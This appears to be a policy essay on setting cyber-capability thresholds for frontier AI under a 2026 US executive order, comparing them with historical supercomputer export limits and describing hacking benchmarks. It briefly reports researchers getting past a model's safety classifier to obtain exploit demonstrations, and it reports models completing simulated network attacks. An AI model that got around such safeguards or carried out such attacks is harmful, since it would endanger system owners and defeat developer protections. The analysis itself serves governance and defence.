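# Setting and updating capability thresholds for covered AI models

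## The covered-model threshold and the objection to it

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability above which a government or developer treats an AI model differently, for example by reviewing it before release, securing it more tightly, or limiting who may use it. In June 2026, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed US agencies to set such a threshold for hacking ability. A model with strong enough cyber capabilities becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then show it to the government, and after that to a chosen group of outside organisations, before releasing it more widely.

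The threshold level is classified, but it would be hard to set even if it were public, because models improve much faster than the systems they might attack. A level that covers only one or two exceptional models in the summer of 2026 may cover every new model from every leading developer a year later. This is blanket coverage, in which the threshold no longer separates one frontier release from another.

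### Measuring ability, or counting compute

Earlier rules mostly relied on the amount of computing power used in training, which avoided the problem of measuring ability. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can work out this figure before training begins by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in total, which is above the EU threshold and below the old American one.

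Training compute is a convenient measure, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in hacking skill, depending on their data and training methods. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can gain abilities beyond what its own training compute would lead one to expect. The measure also leaves out inference compute, the computing power used while a model works on a task, and the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it run many steps or work with other models.

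A capability threshold addresses the ability directly, but applying one requires a model to test, tasks that are hard enough, and some confidence that the test drew out what the model can really do. Someone must also decide where to set the threshold. A fixed threshold is a stated level of ability, such as completing a particular simulated network attack without human help, and it stays the same until someone changes it. A relative threshold compares a model with other models ("among the most capable available"), so it changes as they do. A fixed level still needs a justification, and two obvious reference points are the strength of current defences and the baseline, meaning what an attacker can already do with tools and models that anyone can obtain.

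### What the order requires

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did much to bring about the order. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would provide the new model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The worry was that a model able to find long-overlooked flaws in crucial software would help attackers as well as defenders. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 high-severity vulnerabilities in its first month of testing. By early May, the administration appeared to be rethinking its hard line against AI safety measures, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

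According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30.

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to do two jobs. The officials were the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the White House, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science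 and technology assistant, and the Commerce Department, through its standards institute, NIST.

Their first job was to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model should count as covered. The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the CISA Director and others from the Department of War. Which determination this means is not quite clear. Read strictly, the phrase refers to the threshold. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), takes it to mean the designation of individual models, as do Rosen and O’Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,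 a think tank. The strict reading plausibly lets the NSA Director change the threshold later, whereas under the other reading the Director applies a threshold that three departments set together.

The second job was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners";
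- work with the government to choose those trusted partners, the organisations that get early access in order to find and repair weaknesses, above all in critical infrastructure.

The order gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Much of the press coverage instead describes the 30 days as a period before public release. The public gets the model after the partners, and the order sets no length for the partners' turn, so public release could come well over 30 days after the government first receives the model. It could also come sooner, because 30 days is a maximum and the developer and the agencies can agree on less.

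Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that within weeks this clause no longer described what was happening in practice. He cites the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The centre is a critic of the administration, but companies seem to feel the pressure too. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns arose later.

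The order contains no rule for changing the threshold, no review date, no event that should prompt a revision, and no procedure for removing a model from the category once it has become ordinary. The word "maintain" does imply continuing work, and Cooley infers that the process will "presumably" follow the changing frontier. The order also does not specify what the threshold should be measured against, so agencies could calibrate it to current defences, the baseline, or the best existing model and still comply. Rosen and O'Brien raised a version of this concern on the day of the order, when Rosen pointed out that it does not clarify which factors will inform the threshold.

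Their colleagues and O'Brien noted two further limits. The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model with alarming skill in biology would fall below it if its hacking skill were modest. And a framework that starts from a planned release can miss models that a company builds only for internal use, which is why O'Brien wanted the NSA to explicitly include internal models in the benchmarking.

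### The framework of August 2026

On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had met its deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the document with staff from leading AI companies, and reporters began to hear accounts of its scope.

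*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed, proprietary US models with state-of-the-art capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking, as judged by performance benchmarks. The framework exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so no one can withdraw access afterwards. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, Politico, 2026) reported the same exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a slightly different definition on 4 August, covering closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Its sources added that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models once developers have released them.

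The three accounts agree on the main points but are not independent, because all of them rely on unnamed people, most of whom were probably describing the same meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that the White House did not let attendees photograph or scan the document. The accounts also differ in a way that could matter, since a test of cyber capability stays within the order's terms, while "national security risks" could cover much more.

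Neither of the main terms, "state-of-the-art" and national security risk, seems to have a settled meaning. Axios reported that neither was clearly defined, and a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) much the same. People who spoke to Ramkumar expected that developers and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. They thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. The threshold therefore looked selective at the start, since it might leave out at least two serious developers.

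The published accounts do not make clear how this definition fits with the order, which calls for a measured threshold. The two may be compatible. The NSA's classified tests could supply the score at which a model counts as state-of-the-art, and the phrase "based on performance benchmarks" in the Journal's account hints at something like this. Alternatively, the agencies may have a written, fixed level and use "state-of-the-art" as shorthand when they talk to companies. Or the test may be the comparison with other models. The threshold would then be relative, and would behave quite differently from a fixed one as models improve.

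The framework also cannot make foreign developers comply. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced open models from China such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exemption for open models may not last, however. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's Daily Signal report *SCOOP* (2026).

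Little more about the criteria emerged in the autumn. In September, people close to the process still listed the definition of a covered model among the open questions. One of them told Axios that, in effect, the government expects companies to recognise when they are making a new frontier model. On 13 October, Conner (2026) still listed the range of models covered as unknown in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. The framework was unpublished at that point, and its secrecy was in dispute.

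Six companies later signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September, and on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the milestones officials announced when they met the signatories on 3 December dealt with internal controls, auditors and board committees, and did not include the covered-model threshold.

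### Kaushik's objection

In June 2026 Divyansh Kaushik, an analyst of technology and national security policy, objected to the idea of a threshold that agencies calibrate to today's defences. Such a bar, he argued, would catch every model within 6 to 12 months, because defences lag while other labs go on releasing capable models. The claim is compressed, and it helps to write out the steps that would get from the premises to the conclusion:

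1. Agencies ask what a model could do to computer systems as their owners defend them now, and set the bar at the level of ability where the answer becomes worrying.
2. At first only the leading model, or the leading two or three, clears the bar. The threshold is selective.
3. Other developers soon reach the same level. The time a rival needs to match the level that the leading model has reached is the follower lag.
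4. Defenders take longer. The defence lag is the time between a model becoming able to exploit a kind of weakness and most exposed systems being safe from it.
5. While systems remain exposed, the original reason for the bar still holds, so an agency that calibrates to defences has no grounds for raising it.
6. Every new frontier release is therefore above the bar, and coverage is blanket.

Steps 3 and 4 are the reasons Kaushik gave. The other steps supply what else his conclusion needs. Step 5 matters more than it first appears to, because without it, slow defences would be unfortunate but would not stop anyone from moving the threshold.

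The objection depends mostly on whether the defence lag is longer than the follower lag. Suppose the leading model crosses the bar at time *t*, the follower lag is *F* and the defence lag is *D*. Blanket coverage begins at about *t* + *F*, and there is a case for raising the bar from about *t* + *D*. If *D* is longer than *F*, the threshold fails to separate frontier releases for *D* − *F*. With an illustrative follower lag of 8 months and defence lag of 20, that would be a year. If defenders finish before the followers arrive, there is no such period and the objection doesn't apply.

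Kaushik's figure of 6 to 12 months is then a claim about *F*, or more exactly about how long the slowest developer that still counts as being at the frontier takes to cross the threshold. That time depends on where the threshold is first set as well as on how fast capabilities improve. A threshold just below the best model of mid-2026 would be only slightly above the followers' models. A threshold well beyond that model would cover no models at first, and how long this lasted would depend on the doubling time, which is how long a measured quantity, such as the length of cyber task a model can complete, takes to double.

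The order also tries to shorten the defence lag. Section 2 creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery of vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and it directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access for trusted partners has the same purpose. If these measures work well, step 4 weakens, but there is reason to doubt that they will work quickly. Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, expects that access alone will not make defenders more secure, because many of the organisations that most need help have tight budgets and small security teams.

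The framework's reported scope limits what "every" can mean. If open-weight models stay exempt, blanket coverage can only mean that all new closed frontier models from US developers are above the threshold. Open models would still matter, because once one reaches the threshold, attackers can freely obtain that level of ability, and the baseline has risen to the threshold. Kaushik also raised the possibility of combining several models and using more inference compute, which bears on whether testing a single model measures the right thing.

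His claim is specific enough to check. The agencies completed the framework in August 2026, so his 6 to 12 months would run from February to August 2027. It would be an early sign that he was right if SpaceX and Meta, the developers that seemed likely to avoid coverage in August 2026, released new models that qualified under an unchanged threshold.

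## What the threshold must separate, and what coverage costs

Whether a threshold has failed when every frontier release exceeds it depends on what the agencies want designation to achieve. Kaushik objects on the assumption that it always has. The agencies could want to give the government and defenders a head start, pick out a few models for deep testing, or have grounds for restricting who may use a model. Blanket coverage does little harm to the head start, but it no longer singles out models for testing, and it makes restricting use much more burdensome.

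### What designation could be for

A head start gives the government and chosen defenders time with a model before attackers can use it. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes what Anthropic's partners achieved in their first month with Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. If every new frontier model went to defenders first, they would have more such opportunities. The fifth model of similar ability would probably find less than the first, and someone would still have to fix what it found. But wide coverage doesn't undermine the aim of giving defenders a head start.

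Deep testing is different because reviewers' time is limited. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, has roughly 30 staff, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). If a team of that size keeps each covered model for the full 30 days, it can spend at most 30 × 30 = 900 person-days on one model. With four covered models a year, well spaced, each can get that maximum. With 24, the team has 30 × 365 ÷ 24, or about 456 person-days for each, and reviews an average of two models at once. Excluding weekends would lower both figures but leave their ratio the same. These numbers are only illustrative, since the NSA may well assign more people to its classified tests. Even a larger team would have to decide which models deserve most of its time, and it couldn't use coverage to decide if every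 release were covered.

Restriction is the most demanding aim. Keeping a model from most of its potential users is justified only if attackers could do something with it that they can't do with whatever else they can get. A threshold for restriction therefore has to separate models that add to attackers' abilities from those that don't. If it covers every release, the government must either restrict them all, which hurts legitimate users each time, or let most of them through, in which case coverage means little. The order's framework provides only for a temporary and voluntary restriction, but in June 2026 the government showed it was willing to go further.

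### The case for seeing every model

In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Maryland that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A good argument for this is that an agency cannot know which models are exceptional until someone has tested them, so to pick a few for deep testing it needs at least a quick look at the rest. A developer's reputation is a poor substitute for that look, since a company that has been behind can catch up with one release.

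American controls on supercomputer exports offer some evidence that a quick review is useful. From 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. At a 1999 hearing of the US House of Representatives, a speaker cited a finding that more than 10 percent of these notices had led the government to demand a formal licence application on security grounds. The speaker took this as proof that the government needed to see where the machines were going. The finding also suggests that a simple notice could be enough to clear most sales, because the government let the large majority proceed without a full application.

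But Kosiba's remark does not show that the NSA wants to designate every model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. The NSA also has its own uses for these systems. Current and former officials told the New York Times that it was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A Semafor column argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, for both offence and defence.

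An agency with those interests has reason to prefer a low threshold. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order for giving the agency a say in both designation and who gets early access. This is a reason to decide which models are dangerous separately from who gets access to them, though it doesn't make wide access a bad idea.

The government can get access to models without designating them as covered. In May 2026, CAISI agreed to test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safety guardrails. Agreements like these can provide the quick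 look at every model, at least from developers willing to sign, so the covered category can stay small.

### Covering too many models, or too few

The obvious drawback of wide coverage is delay, first for the government's review and then for trusted partners' early access. Rasser, who wants Congress to make a 30-day review mandatory, argues that it would run largely in parallel with the security testing developers already do, and that companies can plan for a delay they know about in advance. This seems right for a developer that finishes a model well before its release date, but less so for one that ships within days of finishing. Delay also affects defenders who are not trusted partners, such as a hospital's security team, which would wait as long as criminals do and may be slower to start using the model afterward.

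The harms of covering too few models are less visible. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. If the model is closed, its developer can still withdraw access or tighten the filters, but attackers will still know about any flaws they have already found. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either. The government also learns little about models it has no reason to examine.

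To weigh the two kinds of mistake, let *p* be the chance that a model at the threshold would enable serious harm that review could prevent, *h* the size of that harm, and *c* the burden of covering the model. Coverage is worthwhile when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. The burden includes the attention that reviewers take away from other models, so *c* rises with the number of models covered. Review also prevents less harm when reviewers hurry. An agency that lowers its threshold as a precaution may therefore catch one more moderately worrying model but look less carefully at the most worrying one.

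### The interventions of June 2026

There is little evidence yet about what designation costs, but the government intervened with two developers in June 2026. Neither intervention was a formal designation under the order. The agencies had not finished the framework, and one intervention used export-control law instead.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 18 days later, on 30 June. Rasser traces the order to security researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' guardrails. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the finding, and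 the letter arrived within about a day. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern.

Mythos 5 would write working attack code, and Anthropic had kept it from the general public. Fable 5 came from the same base, but Anthropic had trained it to refuse offensive requests and had put a classifier, a simpler filter that checks each request, in front of it. In an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, says that Amazon's researchers got past the filter and that Fable then found individual vulnerabilities and wrote short demonstrations of how to exploit them. He says Amazon did not claim that Fable would search a huge code base for hours and produce complete attacks, which is what set Mythos apart.

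Stamos argues that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus models and several Chinese models could already do what Amazon had got Fable to do, and that some of them had no filter to get around. He is hardly neutral, since he organised an open letter against the controls and works for an AI security company, and he was speaking only four days after the order. If he is right, the government restricted an ability that attackers could easily find elsewhere, which added very little security.

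Withdrawing access certainly did harm. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. Defenders lost a model that Stamos thought promising for automating the detection of attacks. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the effect on the agency that the order put in charge of designation. There may also be longer-term harm, because a company that has seen an American model disappear on a Friday afternoon has reason to keep an open-weight model, quite possibly a Chinese one, as a backup. Stamos noted that Fable had been out for only about a week, and that pulling an established model would have brought down companies' systems around the world.

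OpenAI's case was milder. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access from that day. The Center for American Progress says Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which made the wait about 12 days.

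The GPT-5.6 preview is a better guide to the possible burden of designation than the 18-day shutdown. The shutdown shows how much damage a crude remedy can do when models are already in use, whereas customers do not yet depend on a model that is still under review. But 12 days is only one observation, from a period when no written standard existed and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A settled process could be quicker, or it could be slower if the same reviewers had to examine several developers' models at once, as they would under blanket coverage.

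### The two-bounds test

Supercomputer export controls faced a similar problem for decades. The United States let exporters sell ordinary computers freely but required a licence above a certain speed, and ordinary computers kept getting faster. In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of where the limit should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, start from three premises that must hold if any limit is to make sense:

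- some problems of great importance to national security need a very fast computer;
- some countries of concern have the skills and the military means to work on those problems;
- fast computers have features that make it possible to control them.

The study derives two bounds from these. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that countries of concern can get despite controls, because exporters cannot control its spread or because those countries can build it or buy it elsewhere. A limit below that speed would burden sellers without denying anything to anyone. The upper bound is the minimum speed needed for the least demanding dangerous use that the lower bound has not already passed. A limit above it would allow a use that controls could still have prevented.

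Let *L* be the lower bound and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the minimum speeds for the various uses. A limit *T* is useful if it is above *L* and no higher than the smallest *a* that exceeds *L*. If no *a* exceeds *L*, no useful limit exists. Likewise, a capability threshold must be above what anyone can already obtain and no higher than the level at which some further serious harm becomes possible.

The study measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. In mid-1995 it put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One cluster of military research uses began at about 7,000, and a cluster of operational uses, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. That left room for a limit between roughly 5,000 and 7,000, but Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to pass that range soon, reaching about 7,500 by late 1996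 or 1997 and exceeding 16,000 before the end of the decade.

A control regime can continue after the lower bound passes a cluster of uses. Once the bound passed 7,000, the government could give up on the research uses and set a new limit to protect the operational ones. The regime fails when nothing worth protecting is left above the lower bound. That point was close by the time of the follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), which the Commerce Department released in 1998. The study found controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Goodman, Wolcott and Homer could still find many military uses for fast computers, but they had trouble finding uses that were extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible without a machine that exporters could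 control.

The two-bounds test shows what an agency needs to find out, but its results depend on the estimates used, and the evidence for those was weak. In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no empirical support for the first study's claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable. The study had treated a model as hard to track once sellers had shipped anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. It also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines, although its sponsors had asked for this. GAO's own enquiries suggested that countries such as China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

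### How the supercomputer limits moved

For the first seven years of a 1984 agreement with Japan, the two governments controlled a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 Mtops. Later increases in the limit came faster and faster, and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records most of them. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers of increasing concern, and Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

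| Announced or adopted | Limit (Mtops) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Any "supercomputer", with rules varying by country |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
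| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the Tier 3 limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary machines quickly overtook the early limits. In February 1993, less than two years after the 195 Mtops agreement, a Silicon Graphics employee complained to President Clinton that her company's workstations exceeded it. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops. Under the 1996 limits, a Russian or Chinese company would have needed a licence for many of them.

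Each large rise in the threshold reduced reviewers' workload somewhat. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO. But the 1996 rules left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was often hard to tell in China. Exporters' reports on where their machines went were incomplete, and 17 computers ended up illegally in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

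Congress responded to the loosened controls with a 1997 law that required exporters to give notice of any sale above 2,000 Mtops to a Tier 3 country and gave agencies ten days to object. The president could raise this notice level, but only by sending Congress a written justification and then waiting six months. The wait soon took up much of the time that a level remained current. On 1 February 2000, as the six months for one increase ended, the administration announced the next. That increase took effect on 14 August, and 16 days later the administration notified Congress of further changes. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set new licensing limits in October. The same month, Congress cut the six-month wait to 60 days.

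In 2002, the government raised the limit too early. It set the limit at 190,000 Mtops because it expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to be common soon, a forecast that came from the industry that stood to gain from a higher limit. GAO later found that this "has not materialized", as IT World Canada reported, and that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a machine.

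GAO had been making similar complaints for years. In 2000 it noted that officials justified raising the limit by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but it could find no clear definition of either term in law or elsewhere. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the increase to 85,000 Mtops inadequately justified because the president's report had not considered all the military uses that the new level would allow. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had called the whole system ineffective, since a country could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster faster than the limit, and GAO did not think a stricter limit would have solved this problem. The Clinton administration came to largely agree, and said in January 2001 that it would have ended the controls if the 1997 law had not required them.

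The next administration kept the controls but changed the measure. According to GAO (2006), the president reported to Congress in February 2006 that he was replacing Mtops with Adjusted Peak Performance, which the report described as better at distinguishing special-order supercomputers from ordinary commercial systems. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, and gives extra weight to processors that handle whole lists of numbers at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into force in April. The new measure could separate machines that the old one had grouped together, but the limit still had to be raised as computers improved. The countries that coordinate these controls agreed in December 2009 to raise it, but the president's report on the change did not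 reach Congress until February 2011, according to the official rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### Where the analogy with AI models fails

Some of this applies well to AI models. Clustering resembles Kaushik's suggestion that attackers could combine several models that are each below the threshold. The two bounds also help correct his claim that an agency has no grounds for raising a threshold while systems remain exposed. If open models reach the threshold, restricting closed ones at the same level achieves little, however weak defences still are, which is a reason to raise the threshold or stop using it for restriction.

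This failure differs from blanket coverage, and either can occur without the other. If every closed American model were above the threshold while open models were still well below it, restriction would still keep some capabilities from attackers, but designation would no longer help reviewers choose between releases. If open models passed a threshold that only half of the new closed models reached, designation would still help reviewers choose, but restriction would be futile.

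In hacking, defenders can raise the upper bound by repairing the flaws that attacks depend on, so that an attack requires more skill. The United States had no way to do the same for weapons calculations. A given calculation needed about the same computing power every year, or a little less as software improved. Giving defenders a head start of a few weeks can therefore do lasting good, whereas delaying the sale of a supercomputer by a few weeks would have achieved almost nothing. Better scaffolds lower the upper bound, because they allow a weaker model to carry out an attack that once needed a stronger one.

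The lower bound is also harder to locate. A country that bought a fast computer kept it, but a closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and, as happened in June 2026, switch the model off worldwide in a day. Stamos counted closed models on public sale as part of what attackers could already get. That is fair if the models' filters are weak or absent, but it overstates the lower bound if developers catch most serious abuse. Attackers can certainly get open-weight models, which are harder to control than supercomputers were because copying them costs almost nothing.

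Export controls on computers mostly restricted foreign buyers, while Americans went on using the machines. Restricting an AI model also keeps it from American defenders who are not among the trusted partners, so restricting too much can weaken the defences that the threshold is supposed to protect. Capability thresholds are also harder to apply consistently. Critics called Mtops a poor guide to what a computer could do, but anyone could calculate it from a machine's specifications and get the same answer, whereas two teams that test the same model for hacking skill may get different results.

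## Measuring a model's cyber capability

A score for hacking skill depends on the test as well as the model. The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 are classified, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published much about how it calculates its scores. So has Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Their work shows what kind of score an agency could base a threshold on, and what the agency would have to specify in advance for that score to be meaningful.

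### Four kinds of measurement

Most cyber tests are isolated challenges, usually in the capture-the-flag format. Testers build a small system with a weakness and hide a string of text that the model can reach only by exploiting the weakness. A program can check the answer, so testers can run many challenges cheaply and sort them by difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill on its own, while a real attack on a company may take dozens of steps across many machines.

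Simulated network ranges test whether a model can combine these skills. A range is a set of connected machines with accounts, services and weaknesses, and the model must get from a starting point to a final objective. It may fail because it lacks hacking skill or, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out, because it cannot keep to a plan through a long attack. The reason hardly matters when judging whether a model can attack on its own, but a skilled criminal using the model as an assistant can supply the plan, so a range could make the model look safer than it is.

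Counts of real vulnerabilities make a poor basis for a threshold, although they are hard to dismiss as laboratory results. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview and 22 in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. These counts are hard to compare because the models searched different versions, quite possibly with different amounts of effort. A count also depends on how many flaws the software had to begin with and whether someone treats two related bugs as one. Once the flaws are fixed, nobody can repeat the test on the current version.

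Irregular's FrontierCyber suite avoids some of these problems. It gives a model a specific goal on real, current software or hardware that has no planted flaw. Irregular compares models on the same snapshot of the suite. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

A time horizon converts results on many challenges into a length of time. Testers estimate how long a human expert would need for each challenge, then fit a curve to the model's success rates. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

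*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*)),

where *a* reflects the model's overall ability and *b* how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the *t* at which *p* equals 0.8, which works out as e^((*a* − ln 4)/*b*). The 50% horizon is e^(*a*/*b*), which is 4^(1/*b*) times as long. If *b* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon at 80% reliability has an eight-hour horizon at 50%, so a threshold of "eight-hour tasks" means little without a stated reliability.

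AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are a common measure of inference compute. The human completion times are the weak part of the method, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more.

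The choice of test can decide which models a threshold covers. On Irregular's isolated challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On Irregular's longer attack scenarios, they averaged 27% and 59%, and on challenges that involved evading detection, 51% and 52%. A threshold of 80% on the exploitation challenges would cover both models, while a threshold of 50% on the scenarios would cover only Astra.

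### Results on AISI's ranges

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. It has about 20 machines in four subnets, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model begins with access to the network but no login credentials. It must find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI now estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours, though its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14.

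Early models completed very few steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish.

| Results published | Model | Runs that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
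| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| By July 2026 | Best two closed models on public offer | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The later version of the model also completed AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. The lower of GPT-5.5's two figures comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the July figures come from TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

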